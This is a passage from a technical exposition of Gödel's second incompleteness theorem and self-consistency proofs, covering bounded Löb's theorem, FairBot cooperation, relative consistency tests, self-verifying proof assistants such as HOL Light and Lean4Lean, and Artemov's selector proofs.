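Freund and Pakhomov prove that PA nevertheless has polynomial-length proofs of Con(PA+Con\*(PA), *n*). They first show, in a weak part of PA, that if F(*x*) halts, then PA+Con\*(PA) has no proof of a contradiction with *x* or fewer symbols. For a particular *n*, PA then needs to prove only that F(*n*) halts. Nobody could run that computation, because its result is far too large, but PA can prove in polynomially many symbols that it halts, using a method for induction along ordinals that goes back to Gerhard Gentzen.

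An agent that reasons in PA could therefore obtain a fairly short bounded certificate for the slow consistency statement Con\*(PA), a new axiom that PA can't prove. Freund and Pakhomov show that the first step of their method becomes false for Con(PA), so the method can't refute Pudlák's conjecture. They also give a new proof that Con(PA) is equivalent to slow consistency iterated ε₀ times, which shows how much weaker a single application is than Con(PA).

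### Löb's theorem with a length limit

By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if S is provable, then S", then T proves S. Agents that search only for short proofs need a version with a length limit, but simply replacing "S is provable" with "S has a T-proof of at most a million characters" makes the theorem false. If S has no T-proof that short, T can prove this by checking every string up to that length. T therefore proves "if S has a T-proof of at most a million characters, then S", whether or not it proves S. When S is 0 = 1, this conditional is Con(T, 1,000,000).

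Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version for a whole family of statements *p*(*k*), one for each number *k*, with a length limit *f*(*k*) that grows with *k*. Suppose that T has a single proof of

for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a T-proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*).

Then there is a threshold *K* such that T proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above *K*, again in a single proof.

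The limit *f*(*k*) must grow faster than the work needed to verify a proof whose length is any constant multiple of log *k*. Critch expects that work to be roughly proportional to the proof's length in a system designed for easy checking. In that case, *f*(*k*) only has to outgrow every constant multiple of log *k*, as *k* and √*k* both do. His proof system allows binary numerals and abbreviations.

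The proof follows Löb's but also tracks the lengths of proofs. Let *g*(*k*) be a function that grows faster than log *k* but is small enough that T can verify a proof of *g*(*k*) characters using far fewer than *f*(*k*) characters. A version of the diagonal lemma with a parameter gives a formula C(*k*) such that T proves, for every *k*, that C(*k*) is equivalent to "if C(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*)". The following holds for all large enough *k*.

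1. Suppose that C(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters.
2. T can verify that proof, and so prove that C(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters.
3. By the equivalence, these two proofs combine into a proof of *p*(*k*), and its length is less than *f*(*k*).
4. By the assumption of the theorem, *p*(*k*) is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 establish "if C(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*)", which is equivalent to C(*k*).
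6. The argument so far is a single proof of fixed length that covers every large *k*. To apply it to one particular *k*, T only needs a number of extra characters proportional to log *k*. So C(*k*) does have a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters.
7. By step 5, *p*(*k*) is true.

Critch applies the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each program's choice seems to depend on the other's. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs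 would do, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement "FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy". FairBot's code guarantees that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. By the theorem, the two programs cooperate for every large enough *k*.

Now let *p*(*k*) be 0 = 1 for every *k*, and let *f*(*k*) be *k*. By the theorem, T is then inconsistent if it has a single proof of "for every *k*, Con(T, *k*)", which is equivalent to Con(T). C(*k*) becomes equivalent to "C(*k*) has no proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters", the kind of sentence that gave the lower bound on proofs of Con(T, *n*). The theorem does not rule out separate proofs of Con(T, 1), Con(T, 2) and so on, because Step 6 needs a single proof that T can adapt to each *k* with about log *k* extra characters, while separate proofs of Con(T, *k*) have at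 least *k*^ε characters each.

The result about the original car needed no bounded version, because a consistent T has no proof of Con(T+P) of any length, let alone one of at most a million characters. Löb's theorem does need one, because it guarantees only that a proof exists, and a limited search might stop before finding it. Critch's version rules this out for large *k*. A single proof covers every *k* above *K*, which gives each such *p*(*k*) a proof of about log *k* characters, well within a limit of *k*. His theorem gives no value for *K*, so it does not establish that a limit of one million is large enough.

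## Consistency proofs that remain possible

A bounded certificate does not rule out a contradiction in T longer than its bound. Other consistency proofs rule out contradictions of every length, but each one assumes Con(T), is carried out in a theory other than T, or concerns a theory weaker than T.

### If T is consistent, so is T+P

A consistent T can't prove Con(T+P), but for many sentences P it can prove the conditional Con(T) → Con(T+P). A proof of this conditional is called a relative consistency proof. It shows that adding P introduces no contradiction unless T already had one, which might satisfy a designer who trusts T.

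The usual method is to interpret one theory, V, in another, S. We choose a formula of S that picks out the objects V's variables will range over, and a formula of S for each of V's symbols. Every sentence of V then has a translation in S, in which "for every *x*" becomes "for every *x* of the chosen kind". The translation is an interpretation if S proves the translations of all V's axioms. S then proves the translation of every theorem of V, as Cheng notes, because the translation respects the rules of logic. A contradiction in V would therefore become a contradiction in S.

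An interpretation need not preserve what the theory was originally about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a simple theory of ancestors, which can be interpreted in arithmetic even though ancestors are not numbers.

A program can translate a proof line by line, and T can prove facts about such a program. To prove Con(T) → Con(T+P) from an interpretation of T+P in T, T must also prove that every translated axiom of T+P has a T-proof. If T has infinitely many axioms, a single proof must cover them all.

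Gödel applied this method in the late 1930s to the continuum hypothesis, which states that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the set of all real numbers. Working in ZF, the standard Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms for sets, he restricted "for every set" to the constructible sets, which are built in stages.

1. The first stage is empty.
2. Each new stage consists of the subsets of the previous stage that a formula can define, where the formula may mention members of the previous stage and its quantifiers range only over them.
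3. After infinitely many stages, a further stage collects everything so far, and the process continues. The ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers, number the stages.

ZF proves that all its own axioms and the continuum hypothesis hold when "set" means "constructible set", so a contradiction derived from ZF and the continuum hypothesis translates into a contradiction in ZF alone. The continuum hypothesis holds under this reading because every constructible set of natural numbers appears at a stage with only countably many stages before it, and each of these stages has only countably many members. The number of such stages is the smallest uncountable size, so there are no more constructible sets of natural numbers than that. Since there are as many real numbers as sets of natural numbers, no size lies between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers.

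The constructible sets also satisfy the axiom of choice, and Paulson checked that half of Gödel's result by computer in *The Relative Consistency of the Axiom of Choice Mechanized Using Isabelle/ZF*. He describes the formalisation as unusually long and not entirely satisfactory, because two parts of the proof do not fit together. The original argument relies heavily on reasoning about formulas and proofs, while Isabelle/ZF reasons about sets. To Paulson, it seems impossible to solve the problem without also formalising the reasoning about formulas and proofs.

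In 1963 Paul Cohen proved by a different method that if ZF is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the negation of the continuum hypothesis. An agent that admits any relatively consistent axiom could therefore admit either the hypothesis or its negation, just as it could with Rosser's sentence.

### Relative consistency as an admission test

Suppose the car replaces step 4 with a search for a T-proof of Con(T) → Con(T+P). Unlike the original test, this one can succeed when T is consistent. Assume T is sound. If T proves P, then T+P has the same theorems as T, and T can prove this, so P passes. If T refutes P, then T proves not-Con(T+P). If T also proved the conditional, it would prove not-Con(T), which is false. A sound theory can't prove a false statement, so P fails.

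The test therefore gives the right answer for every sentence P that T can prove or disprove, but the car could have settled those by searching for proofs of P and not-P. A consistency test would only be useful for sentences that T can't settle, and it does badly on those.

It admits not-Con(T). The formalised second theorem is

T ⊢ Con(T) → not-Pr(Con(T)).

T refutes not-Con(T) exactly when it proves Con(T), so not-Pr(Con(T)) is equivalent in T to Con(T+not-Con(T)). Substituting one for the other gives

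T ⊢ Con(T) → Con(T+not-Con(T)),

which is what the test requires of not-Con(T).

Con(T) fails the relative consistency test, which admits a sentence A as a new axiom exactly when T proves Con(T) → Con(T+A). Suppose that T proved Con(T) → Con(T+Con(T)), and let V be T+Con(T). V has Con(T) as an axiom, so V would prove Con(V). By the second theorem, V would be inconsistent, so T would prove not-Con(T). A sound T does not prove this, because it is false. Since T proves that Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to Con(T), G also fails the test, although it is true, and its negation passes.

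A relative consistency test, which lets an agent adopt a sentence P once it proves that adding P to its axioms preserves their consistency, can lead the agent from sound axioms to a contradiction. Suppose an agent with sound axioms T adopts the false sentence not-Con(T), which passes the test. Its axioms now form the theory U = T + not-Con(T), which proves not-Con(U). U therefore proves Con(U) → Con(U+P) for every P, including 0 = 1, so the agent could adopt 0 = 1 next.

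The test is safer for sentences of the form "no number passes this check". If P has this form, the general result behind D3 gives T ⊢ not-P → Pr(not-P), which is equivalent to T ⊢ Con(T+P) → P. So if P passes the test, T proves Con(T) → P. When T is sound, Con(T) is true, and so is P. But T+Con(T) proves every sentence the car could admit this way, so a designer could skip the test and add Con(T) as an axiom.

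ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) and ZFC+not-Con(ZFC) are equiconsistent, meaning that each is consistent if the other is. But as Bresolin and Mamino (2026) point out in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, a proof in the second theory would hardly persuade anyone that its conclusion was true.

### When one theory interprets another

The car could instead require an interpretation of T+P in T. Let T contain Peano arithmetic, with induction for every formula in its language, and let V be any theory whose axioms a program can list. By a theorem of Steven Orey and Petr Hájek, T interprets V if and only if T proves Con(F) for every finite set F of V's axioms.

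The interpretation built from these separate consistency proofs uses the longest consistent initial part of V's list of axioms, or the whole list if all of it is consistent. T proves that this collection is consistent, whichever it is. The standard construction of a model from a consistent theory, carried out in arithmetic within T, then gives a model of the collection. Because T proves the consistency of each finite part of V, it also proves that each particular axiom of V belongs to the collection and so holds in the model.

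The results for Con(T) and not-Con(T) are the same as before. Peano arithmetic and every T of the kind just described are reflexive, which means that each proves Con(F) for every finite set F of its own axioms. If F is a finite set of T's axioms large enough for the second theorem to apply to it, then T proves Con(F) and, by the formalised second theorem for F, also Con(F+not-Con(F)). A contradiction in F is a contradiction in T, so T proves Con(F+not-Con(T)) as well. Every finite set of T's axioms is part of such an F, so T interprets T+not-Con(T).

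Now suppose that T interpreted T+Con(T). Then, for the same F, T would prove Con(F+Con(T)). If T were inconsistent, F would refute Con(T), so F+Con(T) would be inconsistent. T can prove this implication, so it would prove Con(T), which a consistent T can't do.

### Checking T from a stronger theory

A theory other than T can prove Con(T). ZF, for example, proves Con(PA). ZF can construct the set of natural numbers and define truth for every sentence about them, so it can complete the argument from truth that PA can't complete about itself. According to *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, much weaker axioms about sets are enough.

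Let V be a theory that contains basic arithmetic and proves Con(T). If T were inconsistent, the derivation of a contradiction could be verified in V, so V would also prove not-Con(T) and be inconsistent. Anyone who believes that V is consistent should therefore believe that T is consistent, even if they do not believe everything that V proves.

If a theory V contains all the axioms of a theory T, as T+Con(T) does, or a translated copy of them, as ZF does for PA, then V's consistency implies T's, even without a proof of Con(T) in V. Such a proof is still useful because further arguments in V can use Con(T) as a premise, such as arguments about what T can't prove.

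Gerhard Gentzen's proof from the 1930s avoids this circularity. It uses primitive recursive arithmetic, which has only limited induction, together with one further principle that PA does not prove. The combined theory doesn't contain PA. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* states the principle in terms of nested lists.

The empty list, [], is an ordinal. So is any finite list of ordinals in which no item is larger than the one before it. When two lists differ, the list with the smaller item at the first difference is smaller. If one list ends before any difference appears, the shorter list is smaller. So [] is smaller than [[]], which is smaller than [[], []], and every list of empty lists is smaller than [[[]]].

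Gentzen's principle is that if a program outputs a sequence of ordinals that never increases, the output eventually stops changing. Suppose the ordinals are written as nested lists and the program starts at `[[[]]]`. Its first step down could be to a list of a million empty lists, or a trillion, but every later step down must remove at least one of them. A deeper starting list allows much longer descents, all of which still end. PA can prove that they end for each fixed depth of nesting, but not for all depths at once.

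The proof connects these lists to PA through a game played with a finite collection of sentences on a board. The player wins when a true equation or a true negated equation appears on the board.

- If the player points to a sentence "A or B", she adds A or B to the board. From "some *x* has the property", she adds the claim for a number of her choice.
- If she points to "A and B", an adversary replaces it with A or with B. If she points to "every *x* has the property", he replaces it with the claim for a number of his choice.

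Gentzen showed how to turn any PA-proof into a winning strategy for the sentence it proves. The strategy has an ordinal that decreases as the game proceeds, and the principle that these ordinals cannot decrease forever guarantees that the game ends. The sentence 0 = 1 is a false equation with no connectives or quantifiers to break down, so it has no winning strategy, and PA therefore doesn't prove it.

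The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky said in a 2010 lecture that he did not find Gentzen's consistency proof for PA convincing, because its principle goes beyond the usual induction techniques and people accept it only as self-evident. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* replies that the principle has an ordinary inductive proof, and that mathematicians accept a theorem about graphs whose proof uses far stronger induction. An objection that a consistency proof must use a weaker theory than the one it checks would rule out every consistency proof for PA, not just Gentzen's. A sceptic can still deny that the principle is as finitary as Gentzen hoped, since its justification seems to need infinite sequences, and the program that outputs the ordinals gives no general way to calculate when its output will stop changing.

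Harvey Friedman addressed a different doubter, someone who accepts everyday mathematics but considers PA artificially strong. His main assumption was that every bounded infinite sequence of rational numbers has a subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together, a form of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem from first-year analysis. He showed that if PA is inconsistent, so is the system that combines this assumption with a weak base theory. The system recovers PA's induction axioms because the assumption lets it form sets that no program can decide.

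### Adding consistency statements one after another

An agent that wants to prove Con(T) can add it as an axiom, but it then has a new theory to check. Let T₀ be T, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ + Con(Tₙ). Each theory after T₀ proves that the one before it is consistent. If T₀ is sound, every theory in the sequence is sound, but none of them proves its own consistency.

Soundness matters even for the first step, because adding a true consistency statement to a consistent theory can produce an inconsistent one. The theory U is consistent if T is, but it proves not-Con(U), so U+Con(U) is inconsistent.

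Combining all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on gives a theory T_ω that proves every Con(Tₙ) but not Con(T_ω). A designer can add Con(T_ω) and repeat the process. Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939 and found that every true sentence of the form "no number passes this check" has a proof at some stage soon after T_ω. But whether the proof appears there depends on how a program describes the stages, and Turing's construction builds the sentence's truth into that description. Choosing the right description is therefore as hard as finding out whether the sentence is true.

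An agent that reasons in T₅ can prove that another agent's theory T₄ is consistent, but T₅ itself then needs justification. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* points out that this regress doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem, because every proof of consistency assumes something, and one can always ask for a proof that those assumptions are consistent.

### Checking only part of T

The car could avoid the regress by checking the consistency of a theory weaker than its own. PA is reflexive, meaning that it proves that each finite set F of its axioms is consistent. This covers proofs from F of any length. The argument uses a limited truth definition, like the argument for Con(PA, *n*). One definition is enough for F, because any contradiction derivable from F has a derivation whose formulas are no more complex than those in F.

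PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its axioms, but it can't combine these proofs into one that covers every finite set. A proof of a contradiction in PA would use only finitely many axioms, so a single proof that every finite set is consistent would give a proof of Con(PA). No finite set of axioms has exactly the theorems of PA either, because PA would prove that set consistent and hence prove its own consistency.

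A search limited to L characters can use only the axioms of T that have L characters or fewer. These form a finite set, F_L. If T is PA, it proves Con(F_L), the consistency of all the axioms that the car can use within its limit. But Con(F_L) implies Con(T, L), so Friedman's lower bound on proof length also applies to a proof of Con(F_L). The car also has to rely on T, which contains F_L, to carry out the proof.

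Reflexivity doesn't help the agent decide whether to accept a new proposition P either. Once the agent has accepted P, its theory T+P proves Con(F+P) for every finite part F of T, but it would prove this even if P were false. The agent could instead require T to prove all these statements before it accepts P. By the Orey–Hájek theorem, T can prove them all exactly when T interprets T+P. Since T interprets T + not-Con(T), not-Con(T) would again pass the test.

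### A road map without arithmetic

The checks become easy if the car keeps its road map simple and separate from the theory in which it reasons. Consider a map M in propositional logic with seven basic statements. The statement *b* means that a bridge on the FAST route is open. The statements *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ mean that the arrival time by FAST is 1pm, 2pm and 3pm respectively, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the corresponding statements for SLOW. Each route's arrival time is defined whether or not the car takes that route. M has eleven axioms.

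- FAST has exactly one arrival time. (This takes four axioms, "*f*₁ or *f*₂ or *f*₃" and one for each pair that can't both be true.)
- SLOW has exactly one arrival time. (Four more.)
- If *b*, then *f*₁.
- If not-*b*, then *f*₃, because the car has to make a detour.
- *s*₂.

Let *b*, *f*₁ and *s*₂ be true and the other four statements false. All eleven axioms are then true. The rules of propositional logic preserve truth under any assignment of truth values, so everything M proves is true under this one. A contradiction is never true, so M doesn't prove one, however long its proofs are. T can carry out this argument, so T ⊢ Con(M). T needs to prove the general fact about the rules only once, and each additional axiom adds only a short calculation.

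The car can now run step 4 on the map. Each of its nine candidate sentences states one arrival time for FAST and one for SLOW. A candidate P is consistent with M if at least one of the 128 assignments makes P and all eleven axioms true. Seven candidates fail, six because they state the wrong time for SLOW and one because FAST can't arrive at 2pm whether the bridge is open or closed. In the two consistent candidates, SLOW arrives at 2pm and FAST arrives at either 1pm or 3pm.

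The car accepts whichever of the two candidates comes first in the shuffle, so it takes SLOW half the time. If the map also has *b* as an axiom, only the candidate with FAST at 1pm passes, and the car always takes FAST. M then proves or refutes each of the seven basic statements, so a sentence is consistent with M exactly when M proves it. The consistency test works as the designer intended, though searching for a proof of P would give the same result.

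For M, the consistency oracle from earlier is an ordinary program. It may be slow, since each new basic statement doubles the number of assignments, and a map with 300 basic statements has about 2 × 10^90 assignments. But anyone who finds an assignment that works can give it to the car, and checking it takes time proportional to the size of the map.

M no longer describes the car, because it can't express general statements such as "the search finds a proof of this sentence" or "if the car finds such a proof, it takes FAST". Although the car's search is finite, a designer can't add a basic statement for each step if the search is exhaustive, because a map with *n* basic statements has 2^*n* assignments to check, which is more than *n*. A general theory of searches would have to bring back strings and rules, and with them enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply.

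The proof of Con(M) also doesn't show that T is consistent. The car still needs T to prove general facts about its own behaviour or about another program, such as FairBot.

### How proof assistants check themselves

People who build proof assistants have used several of these methods to try to prove that their own checkers are reliable. They have to prove that the program accepts only proofs that the rules of the logic allow, and that the logic is consistent. Gödel's theorem restricts only the consistency proof.

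HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, whose variables can range over functions and sets as well as individual objects. Its kernel is only about 400 lines of OCaml. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of that kernel. Since HOL (the logic) can't prove Con(HOL), he proved two similar statements.

- HOL with an extra axiom proves Con(HOL). The axiom provides an infinite size larger than that of the natural numbers, such that any smaller size *k* also has 2^*k* below it. Ordinary set theory proves that such a size exists.
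- HOL proves the consistency of HOL without its axiom of infinity. Every type in this weaker logic can stand for a finite set, so any infinite set has room for a model of them all.

The two proofs are almost identical because both rely on the same property of sizes. Each shows that every rule preserves truth in a model made of sets, and then that some sentence has no proof in the logic.

Harrison argues that the second result is useful even though it omits the axiom of infinity, because almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming variables, and such bugs produce contradictions with or without that axiom. His proof covers renaming but not the kernel's rules for introducing definitions. His model also leaves out some features of OCaml, including a known loophole that lets a program alter the text inside supposedly protected objects.

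A bug in HOL Light might have let through a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison thinks a bug is unlikely to appear for the first time in that proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs for checking by Isabelle/HOL, a system with a quite different internal design.

Ramana Kumar and co-authors added the missing definitions in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. Working in HOL4, a related proof assistant, they proved that HOL Light's logic is sound and consistent, including its rules for defining new types and constants and its three axioms. They also verified a working kernel written in CakeML, a programming language designed for verification. To include the axiom of infinity, their consistency theorem assumes that a suitable universe of sets exists, which HOL4 can't prove without further axioms.

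In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, which extends this work to a complete version of HOL Light. Its correctness theorem covers the machine code that runs, so it also rules out errors in the compiler. The theorem still needs the assumption about sets, because that assumption concerns the logic and not the program.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built on Harrison's formalisation to connect statements in HOL with statements about a model of HOL inside HOL. They too had to assume that a "large enough" type exists. They aimed to match the assumption of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that standard set theory can't prove one exists.

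The proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, uses a different kind of logic, in which checking a proof means checking that an expression has the right type. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) describes a type checker for Coq, written and verified in Coq itself. The project, now MetaRocq, proved the checker correct and complete, meaning it accepts exactly the expressions the formalised rules allow. It also proved that the order of computation steps doesn't affect the result and that computing an expression preserves its type.

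The checker compares expressions by computing them, so it needs these computations to finish. According to *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023), MetaCoq assumes this property, called normalisation, for the theory it formalises. Normalisation would imply consistency, because a finished computation of a proof of False would have to begin with one of the basic ways to build such a proof, and there are none. By Gödel's theorem, Coq's full theory therefore cannot prove its own normalisation if it is consistent. The 2024 version of *Lean4Lean* says that MetaCoq also took as an axiom the part that checks whether recursive definitions are acceptable, which had been a source of soundness bugs in Coq.

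Lean4Lean is a checker for Lean, written in Lean, that can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. In tests reported in 2024, this took about 59 minutes, compared with about 45 for the official kernel. In the latest version of the paper *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro reports that he has verified the main body of the type checker, but the verification relies on some properties of the typing rules that are still conjectures. He had earlier published proofs of several of them, but then found an error in a technical lemma.

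Carneiro doesn't try to prove that the checker's computations always finish. He expects that such a proof would need assumptions about as strong as Lean's whole logic, and some computations in Lean never finish anyway. Lean4Lean instead stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls, a limit high enough for Mathlib. The checker doesn't accept a proof when it reaches the limit, so the limit can't cause it to accept a bad one.

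The attempt to verify the checker exposed a bug in the official kernel. The kernel tracked the variables in an expression with a number stored in 20 bits. When the number was too large to fit, the code signalled an error but then continued with 0, as if the expression had no variables. The kernel could therefore miss a variable in a sufficiently deep expression, and Carneiro worked out how to derive a contradiction from this. Lean's developers fixed the bug after he reported it.

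The verification doesn't yet cover inductive types, where the kernel bug of July 2026 occurred. It also doesn't cover the function that adds new definitions and theorems to Lean's library.

Carneiro also wants to verify that Lean's logic is consistent if a suitable extension of ZFC is consistent. He had already given a proof on paper, using ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, but Lean 4 later added features that the proof did not cover directly. According to the abstract of a POPL talk, *Lean4Lean: Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, nobody had, as of January 2026, formalised the proof that Lean's rules are sound in its intended set-theoretic model.

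Even a complete relative consistency proof wouldn't show that Lean proves only truths about numbers, since the same kind of proof exists for ZFC+not-Con(ZFC). Bresolin and Mamino therefore prove the stronger result that Lean's logic and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. A mathematician who believes those axioms and trusts the checker can conclude from a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture that the conjecture is true.

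## Whether the theorem rules out every proof of one's own consistency

None of these methods gives a consistent T a proof of Con(T). But Gödel's second theorem covers only that one sentence, and only theories with a certain amount of arithmetic. Logicians have therefore tried other sentences that also seem to express consistency, as well as weaker theories. In several of these attempts, a theory does prove something that looks like its own consistency. The question for the car is what it could learn from such a proof.

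### Describing the same axioms differently

Con(PA) refers to the axioms of PA through a formula that is true of their codes and no other numbers. The usual formula describes a check that a program can run. Feferman (1960), in *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting*, replaced it with a formula that picks out the same axioms indirectly, and PA proves the consistency sentence built from this new formula.

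One can list the axioms of PA as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and count Aₙ as an axiom only if no contradiction follows from A₁ to Aₙ. If PA is consistent, this condition excludes none of them.

1. Suppose that a contradiction follows from axioms that meet the condition.
2. Its proof uses finitely many of them. Let Aₙ be the one that comes last in the list.
3. Since Aₙ meets the condition, no contradiction follows from A₁ to Aₙ.
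4. But every axiom in the proof is one of A₁ to Aₙ, so the supposition is false.

Cheng explains that the second theorem does not apply because Feferman's formula satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3. D1 holds because PA is reflexive, so it can prove of each particular axiom that the axiom meets the condition. D3 would require PA to prove that if an axiom meets the condition, then PA can prove that it does. A calculation can't confirm that an axiom meets the condition, because the condition rules out contradictions of every length.

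Feferman's sentence says that the axioms of PA selected by a certain formula are consistent. It would be true even if PA were inconsistent, because the formula would exclude the first axiom whose addition to the list produced a contradiction, and every axiom after it. The sentence would then describe a shorter, consistent list, while an agent that reasons in PA would go on using the full one. If PA is consistent, it can't prove that the formula selects all its axioms, because together with Feferman's sentence, which PA does prove, that would give a proof of Con(PA).

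In *My route to arithmetization*, Feferman recalls using the formula to show that PA interprets PA+not-Con(PA). The logician Per Lindström later pointed out to him that this result has a two-line proof. Feferman did not propose the formula as a way to establish consistency.

### Ignoring contradictions that come too late

Rosser's formula Pr\*(S), from the proof that R and not-R are both consistent with T, means that some number codes a proof of S and no smaller number codes a proof of not-S. Every T proves the corresponding consistency sentence, not-Pr\*(0 = 1).

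Let *k* be the code of T's short refutation of 0 = 1. A proof of 0 = 1 with a code above *k* doesn't count, because the refutation comes first. If T is consistent, no number up to *k* codes a proof of 0 = 1, and T can prove this by checking the numbers one at a time. If T is inconsistent, it proves the sentence anyway.

Rosser's sentence is therefore a bounded consistency statement with a very small bound. If the refutation of 0 = 1 takes 50 characters, the sentence rules out only contradictions of up to about 50 characters, so it is true of every inconsistent theory whose shortest contradiction is longer than that.

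An agent could apply Rosser's idea by accepting only the sentence with the shorter proof whenever it finds proofs of both S and not-S. If T is consistent, this changes nothing. Suppose, though, that two map updates conflict, so that T proves both that FAST is open and that it is closed. The car might accept "FAST is open", "if FAST is open, there is no detour" and "there is a detour", because each has a shorter proof than its negation. Together these sentences are contradictory, though no two are direct opposites. D2, the condition on modus ponens, guards against this, and Cheng notes that every Rosser formula violates D2 or D3.

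From 1979 onwards, the philosopher Michael Detlefsen wrote several studies of what the second theorem rules out. According to Grobner, the debate centres on whether the derivability conditions are part of the notion of formal provability or only one convenient way to formalise it. In *Forward*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Chow (2019) recalls that Detlefsen relied heavily on Rosser formulas to argue that Gödel's theorem does not defeat Hilbert's programme, but says he was not persuaded. The derivability condition D2 is hard to give up for an agent that draws further conclusions from what it has proved.

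### One claim for each proof

In *The Provability of Consistency* (2020), the logician Sergei Artemov keeps the standard formulas for axioms and proofs but objects to the words "for every number" in Con(PA). Proofs are finite strings, so their codes are ordinary numbers. Con(PA) also covers nonstandard numbers, which code no real proof. In his view, consistency is a schema consisting of the sentences C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(*n*) is the sentence "*n* does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1" for each ordinary number *n*.

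PA proves each of these sentences by calculation, so adding them all to PA yields no new theorems, whereas adding Con(PA) yields some. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is strictly stronger than consistency, and that the unprovability of Con(PA) does not imply that PA cannot prove its own consistency.

In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) does not count the separate calculations as a proof of the schema, since PA might prove each sentence without being able to prove that it proves them all. He requires a selector proof, which has two parts.

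- The selector is a program that takes a number *n* and outputs a proof of the sentence for *n*. It must be primitive recursive, which guarantees that it always finishes.
- The verifier is a single proof in PA that the selector succeeds for every *n*.

Artemov argues that mathematicians already accept selector proofs. Complete induction is the principle that every number has a property if each number has it whenever all smaller numbers do. PA cannot state this for every property in a single sentence, so the principle is a schema, with one instance for each formula. Textbooks prove it by applying ordinary induction to "every number below *x* has the property". This method turns any formula into a PA-proof of its instance, and PA can verify that the method always works. Artemov says that if this shows that PA proves complete induction, selector proofs should count for consistency too.

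His selector for consistency uses the limited truth definitions that also gave short proofs of Con(T, *n*). Given a PA-proof *d*, it builds another PA-proof.

1. Join all the lines of *d* with "and" to make one sentence, D.
2. Calculate how complex D is, and choose a truth definition that covers sentences of that complexity.
3. Prove D, which is possible because *d* proves each of its lines.
4. Prove "if D, then D is true by this definition", and conclude that D is true by it.
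5. Prove that 0 = 1 is not true by this definition.
6. Conclude that 0 = 1 is not one of the lines of *d*.

Each PA-proof has its own truth definition. No single definition works for all of them, because PA could then prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out.

*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026), a survey of this work, describes more exactly what Gödel's theorem excludes, using a lemma it credits to *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025). Suppose PA can verify that all the selector's outputs use axioms from one finite set W. PA has a truth definition that covers W, so it can prove that whatever W proves is true, and the selector proof becomes an ordinary proof of the general sentence. Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof of PA's consistency, so PA can't verify that a selector proof of its consistency stays within any fixed finite set of axioms.

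The method also works for some theories that T can't be, such as T_ω, which contains the consistency statement of every theory Tₙ in the sequence from the last section. T_ω doesn't prove Con(T_ω). In 2021 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked Artemov what was wrong with this argument that T_ω is consistent. Any T_ω-proof uses finitely many axioms, so it is a proof in some Tₙ. Con(Tₙ) is an axiom of T_ω, so the proof can't end in 0 = 1. Artemov replied that nothing was wrong with the argument and that it was a selector proof in T_ω that T_ω is consistent.

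In the survey, Artemov concludes that the traditional view that no system can formalise a proof of its own consistency has been refuted, though he does not dispute Gödel's mathematics. He says this removes "a long-standing perceived logical barrier" to AI and theorem provers that verify themselves. The remaining problems of safe AI would then be matters of engineering, alignment and formal verification.

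### What a selector does with a real contradiction

Grobner separates the formal part of this argument from the part that is supposed to establish consistency. For any T that contains elementary arithmetic and has axioms a program can recognise, there is a simple selector that checks whether a given number *d* codes a T-proof of 0 = 1.

- If it doesn't, the selector writes out the calculation as a T-proof that *d* does not code a proof of 0 = 1.
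- If it does, the selector copies out the proof of 0 = 1 and uses explosion to derive the same conclusion, that *d* does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

In either case the output is a T-proof of the required sentence, and T can verify this for every *d*. Artemov describes the same selector for PA. He agrees that it proves the schema but denies that it proves consistency, because in the second case the sentence it proves is false.

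Grobner's second selector gives a reason for its conclusion. It collects the axioms that *d* uses into a finite set, finds a T-proof that this set is consistent, and concludes that *d* does not prove 0 = 1. This requires T to be uniformly reflexive, meaning that a single program can generate the consistency proofs for all finite sets of T's axioms. Grobner shows that this holds for PA and ZF, and for all their extensions in the same language with recognisable axioms. He stresses that neither selector yields Con(T) or the soundness schema.

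A common objection to any proof of T's consistency within T is that an inconsistent T would have one too. Artemov answers that he also gives an informal mathematical argument that T is consistent, which fails if T is inconsistent. Formalising this argument in T confirms that it used no assumptions from outside T. He adds that the formal proof is finite, so anyone can check it by hand or with an independent program.

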